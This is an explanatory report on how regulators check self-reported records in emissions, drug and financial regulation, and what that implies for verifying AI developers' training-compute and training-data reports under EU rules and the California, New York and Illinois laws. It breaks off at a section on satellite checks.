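# What Emissions, Drug and Financial Regulation Teach About Checking Self-Reported AI Records

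## What is a self-reported regulatory record?

A self-reported regulatory record is a measurement, log or statement that a firm makes and keeps, and that a government uses to regulate that firm. For example, a sewage works tests its own outflow and sends the results to an environmental agency. Drug factories record how they made and tested each batch of tablets, and listed companies keep their own books and prepare their own accounts. A verifier is a regulator, accredited body or auditor outside the firm who checks such a record. Regulators of pollution, medicines and company accounts have had decades to learn where these records go wrong. AI developers have more recently begun to report in the same way on the computing power and data used to build their models.

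### Why regulators rely on the firm's own figures

The firm owns the instruments, controls access to the site and knows the process, while an inspector who visits for a day sees only what happens that day. GAO's *Environmental Enforcement* (1993), a study of hazardous waste and wastewater rules by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came to depend on firms' own data because inspections were expensive. Self-monitoring also yields readings far more often than visits could, and regulators can use the reports to decide where to send their inspectors. One theory is that having to collect figures and send them to a government agency also makes senior managers pay attention to the pollution itself.

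Regulators can visit only a small share of sites. In fiscal 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 13,711 drug establishments and 29,178 medical device establishments on its register and made 3,732 inspections of manufacturing quality, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. That is roughly one inspection for every eleven or twelve establishments, though the count leaves out some kinds of visit, such as those the agency makes before it approves a product. For drug plants alone, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 quality inspections in the same year against a catalogue of 5,953 sites, or about one for every five. The FDA had made 972 such inspections the year before. In November 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that drug inspections in fiscal 2023 were 36 percent below the 2019 level, a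 drop that the FDA attributed partly to reduced investigator capacity.

Environmental inspectors are spread even thinner. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) reports nearly 8,300 inspections in fiscal 2025 across air, water, waste, pesticides and chemicals combined. State agencies also inspect, but in 1993 the wastewater programme alone covered about 3,400 major dischargers and more than ten times as many minor ones.

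So the regulator relies on the party that knows most, which often has something to lose by reporting truthfully. A treatment plant that reports a breach of its permit risks a penalty and bad publicity. If a design flaw caused the breach, the plant may also have to pay for an expensive repair.

### From measurement to sanction

A reading from a wastewater plant passes through seven steps before it has any legal effect, and it can go wrong at each one. Most of the detail here comes from GAO's study, which is old, but the steps have close counterparts in the other fields.

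**Measurement.** The regulator writes into the plant's permit how often to take samples, where, of what type and by which laboratory methods. A worker then fills a bottle. If he leaves out the preservative, fails to refrigerate the bottle or keeps it too long, whether by mistake or on purpose, the sample changes and the reading is wrong. He can also dilute the sample with tap water, or take it when the plant is discharging less than usual. Even careful sampling can mislead. Neither of the programmes that GAO studied required statistically representative samples, and both left permit writers to judge what a typical sample would be.

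**Log.** The sampler records the date, time and place. The laboratory records when it ran the analysis, how it calibrated its instruments and the results of its quality-control samples. The plant must keep these records for at least three years. An analyst can falsify them by writing down results for samples that nobody analysed (dry-labbing) or by changing the dates on calibration records to avoid recalibrating. An audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted an entry, can expose later tampering but does little against an entry that was false from the start. EPA officials told GAO that routine checks may never detect a plant that holds a sample back until unstable compounds break down and leaves the true sampling time out of the log.

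**Calculation.** Someone converts the raw readings into the figure the rule requires, such as a monthly average or a yearly tonnage, and may use the wrong unit or omit a reading. Firms often estimate their air pollution without measuring it, by multiplying their activity (tonnes of fuel burned, for example) by an emission factor, a generic rate of pollution per unit of activity. Because the rate is generic, the result can be wrong for a particular plant even when the arithmetic is correct. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2001) found that most emissions figures for large sources were based on such factors, although EPA officials generally considered direct methods more reliable.

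**Report.** The plant enters its results on a form that lists each permit limit next to the result, and sends in the form at least once a year, usually monthly or quarterly. A clerk can copy a figure wrongly. A manager can alter the laboratory's numbers before they go on the form, or make up plausible results without any sampling.

**Signature.** An attestation is a statement, signed by an executive or an auditor, that a report or a control meets a stated standard. Under US water rules, a responsible official certifies the discharge report under penalty of law. That official has probably never seen the water samples and relies on what subordinates report. The signature adds no information about the water, but it gives prosecutors a named person and gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing.

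EPA's *Monitoring Compliance* divides outside checks of self-reported records into on-site inspection and off-site review of data. Off-site, an official can compare a new report with earlier ones and with what a plant of that kind should produce. On-site, an inspector can trace the reported figures back to the bench sheets and sampling logs. Most of the regional inspectors GAO interviewed considered this the most effective way to detect fraud. The inspector can also take a separate sample, or split one with the plant and send half to a government laboratory. If the inspector's result differs from the plant's, either side may have made the mistake. Even when they agree, the plant may still exceed its limits at peak production, because the samples may come from a quiet day.

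In practice, many inspectors skipped the tracing. About a third of the state wastewater programmes that answered GAO's survey did it only occasionally or seldom during ordinary inspections of major plants, and nearly half did it that rarely during inspections that included sampling. EPA's inspector general found in 1992 that well over half of the roughly 800 laboratories that tested pesticides had never been inspected at all.

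**Sanction.** A regulator with weak evidence may only watch the plant more closely or seek a civil penalty, while strong evidence can lead to prosecution. Deterrence depends as much on the chance of detection as on the size of the fine. In the simplest model, a firm gains from a false record when the money it saves exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If falsifying saves $1 million and the chance of detection is 5 percent, any fine below $20 million leaves the fraud profitable on average.

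EPA lists the integrity of self-reported data among the things its criminal programme protects. In fiscal 2025 it charged 156 defendants with environmental crimes of all kinds. In the same year it received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. Firms would probably stop making such disclosures if they were penalised as heavily for violations they reported as for violations EPA found itself.

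### Error and fraud

A wrong figure may be an error, which is unintentional, or a fraud, which is deliberate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, makes the same distinction. An error and a fraud may look identical on the page. Partly for that reason, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (European Commission, 2018), which governs the checking of greenhouse gas reports in the EU's carbon market, uses the broader term "misstatement". The term covers omissions, misrepresentations and errors, so a verifier can object to a figure without first proving intent.

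The choice of check depends heavily on whether an error is deliberate. A second person reading the same meter will catch a misread dial, but not a false figure that a manager has told both people to write. Someone committing fraud is working against the verifier and may also have forged the supporting documents.

There is also a grey area that neither word describes well. Few firms hurry to repair a meter that happens to read low.

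### Accuracy and completeness

A report is accurate if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. To test accuracy, a verifier picks a figure in the report and traces it back to the log and the instrument. This will never reveal a pipe that the report omits, because the verifier starts from what the firm chose to include. To test completeness, the verifier has to start from a site plan, delivery notes or an electricity bill and look for the matching entry in the report.

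The largest omission from a self-reported record is a firm that never registers, and the reports on file can't reveal it, however accurate they are. US wastewater rules depend on dischargers coming forward to ask for a permit, and GAO found that about two-thirds of the authorised states had made no attempt to find those that hadn't. EPA officials generally believed that they already knew of all the large dischargers and that any small ones they had missed probably did little harm. Thirteen states did look, and they found more than 200 minor dischargers without permits, including one that was releasing toxic paint sludge and solvents.

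### Checking a number and checking the system behind it

No verifier can recompute everything, so most also check the firm's internal controls, the procedures that should prevent or catch errors and fraud in its records. Under the European Commission's rules, the verifier must judge whether the reported data are free of material misstatement (broadly, misstatement large enough to affect what someone does with the report) and whether the operator followed the monitoring plan that the authorities approved.

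The Commission breaks the danger of a wrong verdict into parts. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone applies a control. Control risk is the risk that the firm's own controls will miss the misstatement, and detection risk the risk that the verifier will miss it too. The Commission calls the overall risk of a wrong opinion a function of all three, and auditors commonly write it as a product:

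overall risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose a figure has a 50 percent chance of material misstatement, and the firm's controls miss 40 percent of misstatements. That leaves a 20 percent chance that the figure is misstated after the controls have run. A verifier who wants to be wrong no more than 5 percent of the time can then use tests that miss one misstatement in four. If the controls catch nothing, the tests may miss only one in ten, which requires much more testing. Good controls therefore reduce the verifier's work, provided they actually operate. They are most effective against honest mistakes by staff and least effective against the managers who run them and can override them.

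### Limited and reasonable assurance

Verifiers rarely claim certainty. The European Commission, for example, requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". The verifier must express this assurance positively, by stating that in its opinion the report is free of material misstatement. It must also plan its work with professional scepticism, assuming that the report may well contain such misstatements.

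Limited assurance relies less on tests and more on questions to management. The verifier usually reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report is wrong. That statement is weaker evidence when the verifier has examined less.

Even a careful review may be designed to find mistakes more than lies. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for audits of AI companies. Audits at the two lower levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The two upper levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues did not think anyone could yet carry them out.

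### Emissions, drugs and accounts

In emissions regulation, firms record what leaves their chimneys, pipes and exhausts. US officials check the reports of factories and treatment plants at public expense. In the EU's carbon market, the operator hires and pays an accredited verifier, who must be independent of both the operator and the authorities. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if the job is bigger than expected. Carmakers test their own vehicles before sale and again once they are in use. Yacobucci (2015) reported in a note for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, that EPA itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year.

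Drug makers record how they made each batch, what their tests found and who did the work. Most of these records stay at the factory, where government inspectors read them during visits. The factory does not choose its inspector or negotiate the price of the inspection. In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent about $221 million of public funds on quality inspections of drug and device plants, and fees from industry also support its field work. It relied on foreign regulators for another 392 routine drug inspections.

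In financial reporting, a company records its sales, debts and payments, and its managers prepare the accounts that investors read. If the company is listed, an independent accounting firm audits the accounts and signs an opinion that gives reasonable assurance. The company pays the firm for the audit. In the United States, a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

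An AI developer's report has the same structure. The developer logs the work of its own chips, calculates its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and compares the total with the threshold above which legal duties apply. It also describes its training data to officials who saw neither the data nor the training run. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that cannot account for all of its computing may have lost track of its own activities or may be trying to mislead its auditors.

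## What must AI developers report about compute and data?

European Union law requires the developer of a large enough AI model to tell the European Commission how much compute was used to train it, and to publish a summary of the training data. California, New York and Illinois also set thresholds based on training compute, but developers there determine for themselves whether a model exceeds the threshold and do not have to report the amount.

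The usual unit of training compute is FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the three states set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. No single meter measures a model's total compute, so the developer has to estimate it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware. To illustrate them, suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), using 16,000 chips for 65 days.

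The architecture-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text. When a standard language model reads a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

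The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they actually achieve. Chips lose time waiting for data, for each other and for engineers to restart a crashed run. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, utilisation of 40 percent and 65 days converted into seconds:

training compute = 16,000 × 5,616,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

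Each input comes from a different set of records.

| Input | Value in the example | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4×10¹¹ | Model configuration file; saved copies of the model |
| Tokens processed | 1.5×10¹³ | Training log (steps × tokens per step); data-loading log |
| Chips | 16,000 | Cluster inventory; job-scheduler log; purchase orders or cloud invoices |
| Running time | 65 days | Scheduler start and stop times; log of crashes and restarts |
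| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Manufacturer's data sheet; record of the number format used |
| Utilisation | 40 percent | The chips' own performance counters; log of training speed |

The developer makes all of these records except the data sheet and the invoices, which come from suppliers who keep their own copies.

Some of the inputs are easy to get wrong. The token count must include every repetition. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model is trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion. A developer who entered the size of the dataset would understate the compute by a factor of 164. The peak speed depends on the number format. Recent chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds of operation equally. The shortcut of six operations assumes that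 a model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of them, so entering the full parameter count gives too high a figure.

Utilisation is the least certain number. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which would raise the estimate for the hypothetical run to 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

Agreement between the two methods may not be evidence that either estimate is correct. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If the developer puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the chips, the days and the peak speed all cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate. The hardware method tests that estimate only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chips' counters.

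### What counts towards the EU total

The calculation above covers a single run, but the EU threshold applies to a cumulative total. The European Commission wants providers (broadly, developers who put models on the EU market) to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges existing models into a new one, it must add the compute used to train them.

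Providers may leave out compute used for evaluations, safety testing, and experiments that fail or that inform only the human researchers. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model, they may also leave out the parent's training. A small model can therefore gain ability from a very large one without its reported compute including that training. Providers may also exclude operations spent repeating intermediate calculations to save memory. The chips do perform these operations, so a developer working from the chips' counters has to subtract them.

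These rules can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose the main run takes 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP and a project to generate synthetic text takes another 10²⁴. If the provider trains the model on the text, the total is 1.05×10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission. If the project fails and the provider throws the text away, the total stays below the threshold. The chip logs would look the same either way, so a verifier would also need records showing whether the text was used in training.

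### The EU notification

The invented model was trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The invented run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days, but the two weeks would start earlier because its developer would have known this from the plan. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute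 use throughout the model's development.

A notification should give the compute to two significant figures (3.6×10²⁵ in the example) and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The provider may use any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent. It should document its assumptions, but under the guidelines it need not send the logs or have a verifier approve the number. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

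A provider can argue in its notification that the model, despite its compute, does not pose systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the argument relied on incorrect information, the Commission can reverse its decision.

More notifications are probably coming, and each additional model adds a self-reported figure to check. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The threshold dates from 2023, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but it had not committed to doing so.

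### Technical documentation and the training-data summary

Other EU duties apply to much smaller models. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, even if its training used more compute than that.

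The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and update it throughout the model's life. It must also make documentation available to companies that build products on the model. The AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can see documentation on request. Most of the material stays with the firm until an official asks for it, as with a drug factory's batch records. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

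Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission published a template for this summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Outsiders who want to check a summary have no dataset to compare it with. An author might recognise a website in the summary that carries her work, but she couldn't tell whether the provider had left out another site that carries it.

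Summaries for older models may also have lawful gaps. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. They may leave out information about the training data that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. A verifier would then have to judge whether the records are really missing.

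### How the Commission can check

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Officials could use these powers to request the scheduler logs and invoices behind a compute figure. The guidelines do not commit the European Commission to requesting them for every notification, or to comparing any training-data summary with the data. The Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages informal contact during training. If providers sign a code of practice, the Commission will focus on whether they keep its detailed commitments. Providers that do not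 sign may receive more requests for information.

A provider that never notifies is harder to catch. The Commission can class a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it can fine the provider for failing to notify. Companies that build on the model can also complain. But someone outside the provider first has to suspect that the model is over the threshold, much as US water officials had to look for factories that had never applied for a permit.

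### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a common regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table, based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), lists the main differences.

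| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
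| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Lawyers disagree about whether New York's threshold also requires a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it does, while Latham & Watkins treats the three states' definitions as practically identical. New York has amended its law, so the two firms may have worked from different versions.

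The invented run, at 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, falls outside all three laws. The same 16,000 chips would need about six months to reach 10²⁶. The total may also differ from the one calculated for the EU. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts integer as well as floating-point operations and adds fine-tuning and other material modifications to the original run. Its definition does not mention synthetic data or the exclusions that the Commission allows.

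In all three states, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

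The Illinois General Assembly also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's contact details. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The required contents do not include training compute or training data.

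State officials receive other information directly. In Illinois, a large developer sends them a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. From 2027 it also files a disclosure statement that names its owners, offices and contacts, but the Act does not list a compute figure among the statement's contents. The developer can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the statement.

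Officials may therefore never see the number that decides whether these laws apply. A developer that calculates 9×10²⁵ operations when the true total is 1.1×10²⁶ would publish no transparency report and, in Illinois, hire no auditor. The Act does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Whether that ban covers a wrong compute figure is doubtful, and even if it does, statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

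The fines are also small by European standards. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for breaking the EU rules, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### The Illinois audit

A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, regards this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

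The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act creates no register of approved auditors. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make it hard to trace a figure back through several logs, or to show a second auditor how the first reached a conclusion.

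The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report. An auditor could ask how the developer calculated its training compute, but the Act does not require the audit to cover that calculation.

Law firms describe the state's access to the report differently. Cooley writes that the developer gives "the audit report" to the authorities. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* specifies that they receive a redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

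The statute supports DLA Piper's account. Under section 10(d)(4) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the developer sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If they ask for access, they get the report "with redactions". The developer may remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

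Section 15(f)(3) exempts any unredacted audit report in the authorities' possession from freedom-of-information requests, but it gives them no right to obtain one. The Attorney General might still get one through a lawsuit or under powers in other laws, which the Act leaves intact. The report should exist, because the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

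The first Senate amendment to the Illinois bill would have given officials more information. It would have let the authorities see the report on request, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". It would also have made the auditor list any noncompliance it identified, whereas the final Act requires the auditor to list material deviations. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that the Senate adopted four amendments before it passed the bill on 21 May 2026. By then the bill allowed wider redactions, but it had also gained some safeguards that the first amendment lacked, including rules on the auditor's competence and financial interests.

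### Federal measures in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary. A binding federal rule could replace some of the Illinois duties, because Illinois will let developers follow a federal regime instead if its agency finds that regime at least equivalent. Morrison Foerster points out that the federal regime would have to include independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose.

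Two legislators, one from each party, have circulated a draft of the "Great American AI Act." According to DLA Piper, it would require large developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. A Virginia law directs state officials to study whether a similar arrangement would be feasible.

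## How are emissions monitored and verified?

An AI developer in the EU reports one compute total per model, while the owner of a coal-fired power plant in the United States must report emissions for every hour the plant runs and keep testing the instruments that measure them. These requirements come from Part 75 of the federal environmental rules, which EPA issued in January 1993 for its Acid Rain Program. Other emissions trading programmes have since adopted Part 75, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

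The Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide through cap and trade. EPA caps total emissions for the year and divides the cap into allowances, each permitting one ton. At the end of the year, a plant must hold at least as many allowances as the tons it emitted, and it can buy more from plants that have extra. A plant that falls short pays a penalty and gives up allowances from future years. A plant therefore saves the price of an allowance for every ton it fails to report. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that the market works only if a ton from one plant equals a ton from any other.

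### Measuring what leaves the chimney

Plants that burn coal or other solid fuel generally need a continuous emission monitoring system. Owners of oil-fired and gas-fired plants can often meter and analyse the fuel instead. In one common design, a probe draws gas from the chimney and a pump sends it to an analyser in a climate-controlled shelter. The analyser measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and a separate monitor measures how much gas flows up the chimney. A computer turns the readings into hourly averages, each of which normally needs at least one valid reading from every quarter of the hour.

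The computer then multiplies concentration by flow. If 50 million cubic feet of gas containing 320 ppm of sulphur dioxide pass up a chimney in an hour, the chimney emits 16,000 cubic feet of sulphur dioxide, which weighs about 2,660 pounds, or 1.3 US tons. Errors in the two readings compound, so if both monitors read 5 percent low, the reported weight is almost 10 percent low.

### Testing the monitor

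Each day the plant runs, the analyser has to measure two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one higher up the scale. The gases come in cylinders traceable to reference materials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. The test is fairly coarse, since a sulphur dioxide reading passes if it is within 5 percent of the span, roughly the top of the instrument's scale. On a 1,000 ppm scale that allows an error of 50 ppm, about 16 percent of the concentration at a plant that normally emits 320 ppm.

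In the stricter quarterly test, the analyser must measure gases at several known concentrations and come within 5 percent or 5 ppm of each. Every quarter the plant's computer also compares the flow of gas with the plant's electrical output. A plant that generates the same power as before should send about the same volume of gas up the chimney, so a large change in the ratio suggests the flow monitor has drifted.

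Once or twice a year, the plant must arrange a relative accuracy test audit. Testers measure the gas in the chimney using an EPA-specified method while the plant's own monitor runs, then compare the results. The monitor passes if its relative accuracy is 10 percent or less. If the figure is 7.5 percent or less, the next test is due in a year instead of six months, so a plant that maintains its monitor well saves the cost of a test.

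If the audit shows that a sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxide or flow monitor reads too low, the plant must scale up its later readings so that it no longer gains from the error. A monitor that averages 380 ppm where the reference method gives 400 would need a correction of about 5 percent. EPA does not require a matching reduction when a monitor reads too high, so the plant keeps paying for tons it never emitted unless it fixes the instrument.

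### Reports and automated checks

The plant sends EPA an electronic report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The report contains hourly emissions and operating data, which a named representative certifies as complete and accurate. The plant also submits its test results. Before filing, it checks everything with EPA's software, which flags errors immediately. Minor problems produce a warning. A critical error keeps the data out of EPA's database until an analyst has resolved it with the plant.

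Most reports pass without errors because the plants have already used the checking software to find and correct them. This saves time, but a clean result shows only that the figures are consistent and in the right form. Someone who invented a quarter's data could use the same software to check whether it would pass.

EPA therefore runs further checks after the reports arrive. One program searches the data for plants that warrant a visit, such as those whose monitors often fail calibration or are out of service for long periods. It also checks for signs of a leaking probe, which lets in air that dilutes the sample and makes emissions look lower. EPA (2023) also has a procedure for desk audits of monitor data, in which officials send the plant follow-up questions and invite the state's monitoring specialist to take part.

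State and local agencies carry out most of the field visits. In the simplest visits, inspectors examine the equipment and records and watch a daily calibration. In more thorough visits, they also watch one of the longer tests. In the most thorough visits, the agency's own staff carry out the test, but not all agencies have the equipment or expertise for this.

### Filling gaps in the data

A monitor produces no valid data when it breaks down, fails a test or misses a test deadline, but the plant must still account for every hour it runs. The plant may report readings from an approved backup monitor or from EPA's reference method. Otherwise, its computer fills the gap with a substitute value. If plants could leave those hours blank, they would gain by switching off the monitor whenever emissions were high.

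The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on monitor availability, the share of the plant's operating hours with valid data. The current tiers for sulphur dioxide are in *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Suppose the monitor on the chimney described above fails for 30 hours. It read 300 ppm just before the gap and 340 just after, an average of 320. In the last 720 hours of valid data, the 90th percentile was 420 ppm (nine readings in ten did not exceed it), the 95th percentile was 450 and the highest reading was 600. The plant's maximum potential concentration, an estimate of the highest concentration it could emit, is 1,000 ppm.

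| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for the 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 420 ppm |
| 90 to under 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 450 ppm |
| 80 to under 90 percent | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | Same | 600 ppm |
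| Under 80 percent | Maximum potential concentration | Same | 1,000 ppm |

If the flow of gas stays constant, the average of 320 ppm would add about 40 tons to the plant's total over the 30 hours. The plant has to report 52 tons if the monitor's availability is at least 95 percent, and about 125 tons if it is below 80 percent. It needs an allowance for each ton it reports. The regulator does not have to find out whether the monitor failed by accident or someone unplugged it, because the plant needs the allowances either way.

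The rules for nitrogen oxides and gas flow have the same tiers but use the previous 2,160 valid hours, and the substitute value mostly comes from hours when the plant was running at a similar output. A plant with a new monitor lacks that history, so it uses simpler averages at first. If it has no earlier valid data at all, a neighbouring section of the eCFR requires it to report the maximum potential value.

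In the top tier, a plant with a good record can fill a gap of up to a day, when its monitor is out, with the average of the hours on either side. An operator who expected a few hours of high emissions could therefore switch the monitor off and have them replaced by the average of cleaner hours. The operator couldn't do this often, because every outage lowers the monitor's availability and frequent gaps might attract an audit.

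Plants with scrubbers or other add-on controls have less opportunity to do this. If they lack operating data showing that the controls were working during the gap, they must report the maximum potential value for those hours, so a plant can't hide a broken scrubber by turning off the monitor. If the data show that the controls were working, the plant may use lower substitute values in the two lowest tiers. EPA made this concession in 2008 because the standard values could greatly exceed the plant's actual emissions.

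The rule also changes what equipment is worth buying. EPA warns owners that saving money on backup monitors may cost them more in allowances later. Some plants use one carbon dioxide monitor to calculate both their carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions, so when it fails they have to fill gaps in both.

### The EU Emissions Trading System

The EU's carbon market relies more on annual calculations than on hourly readings. Before an installation can take part, its operator must write a monitoring plan and have the national authority approve it. The plan sets out the sources of emissions, the meters and laboratory methods, and what the operator will do when data are missing. Most operators then calculate their carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn:

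emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. Suppose a plant burns 100,000 tonnes of coal with 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne and an emission factor of 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. If all the carbon burns, the plant emits 237,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Invoices and weighbridge tickets support the coal tonnage, and laboratory analyses usually support the energy content and emission factor. A laboratory result that is 2 percent too low would save the operator 4,750 allowances.

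After the year ends, the operator reports its emissions and hires an accredited verifier to check the report. The verifier works out where errors are most likely, normally visits the site, and traces figures back to the meters, invoices and laboratory results. The operator must correct any misstatements the verifier finds. If some remain, the verifier judges whether they are material, partly by using a percentage threshold that depends on the installation's size.

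The operator must submit the verified report by 31 March and surrender one allowance for every tonne of emissions by 30 September. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. If an operator fails to submit a satisfactory verified report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, which serves much the same purpose as the substitute values in the United States.

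EPA can spot a single unusual hour in a plant's data, but its officials may not visit for years. An EU verifier inspects the invoices and the laboratory but usually visits only once a year, and the operator chooses and pays the verifier. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when firms can't choose who checks them.

### Comparing monitors with satellites

A monitor can pass every calibration even if someone alters its readings after it records them. To find out whether a plant's reported figures are true, researchers need a measurement that the plant doesn't control, such as satellite readings of sulphur dioxide.

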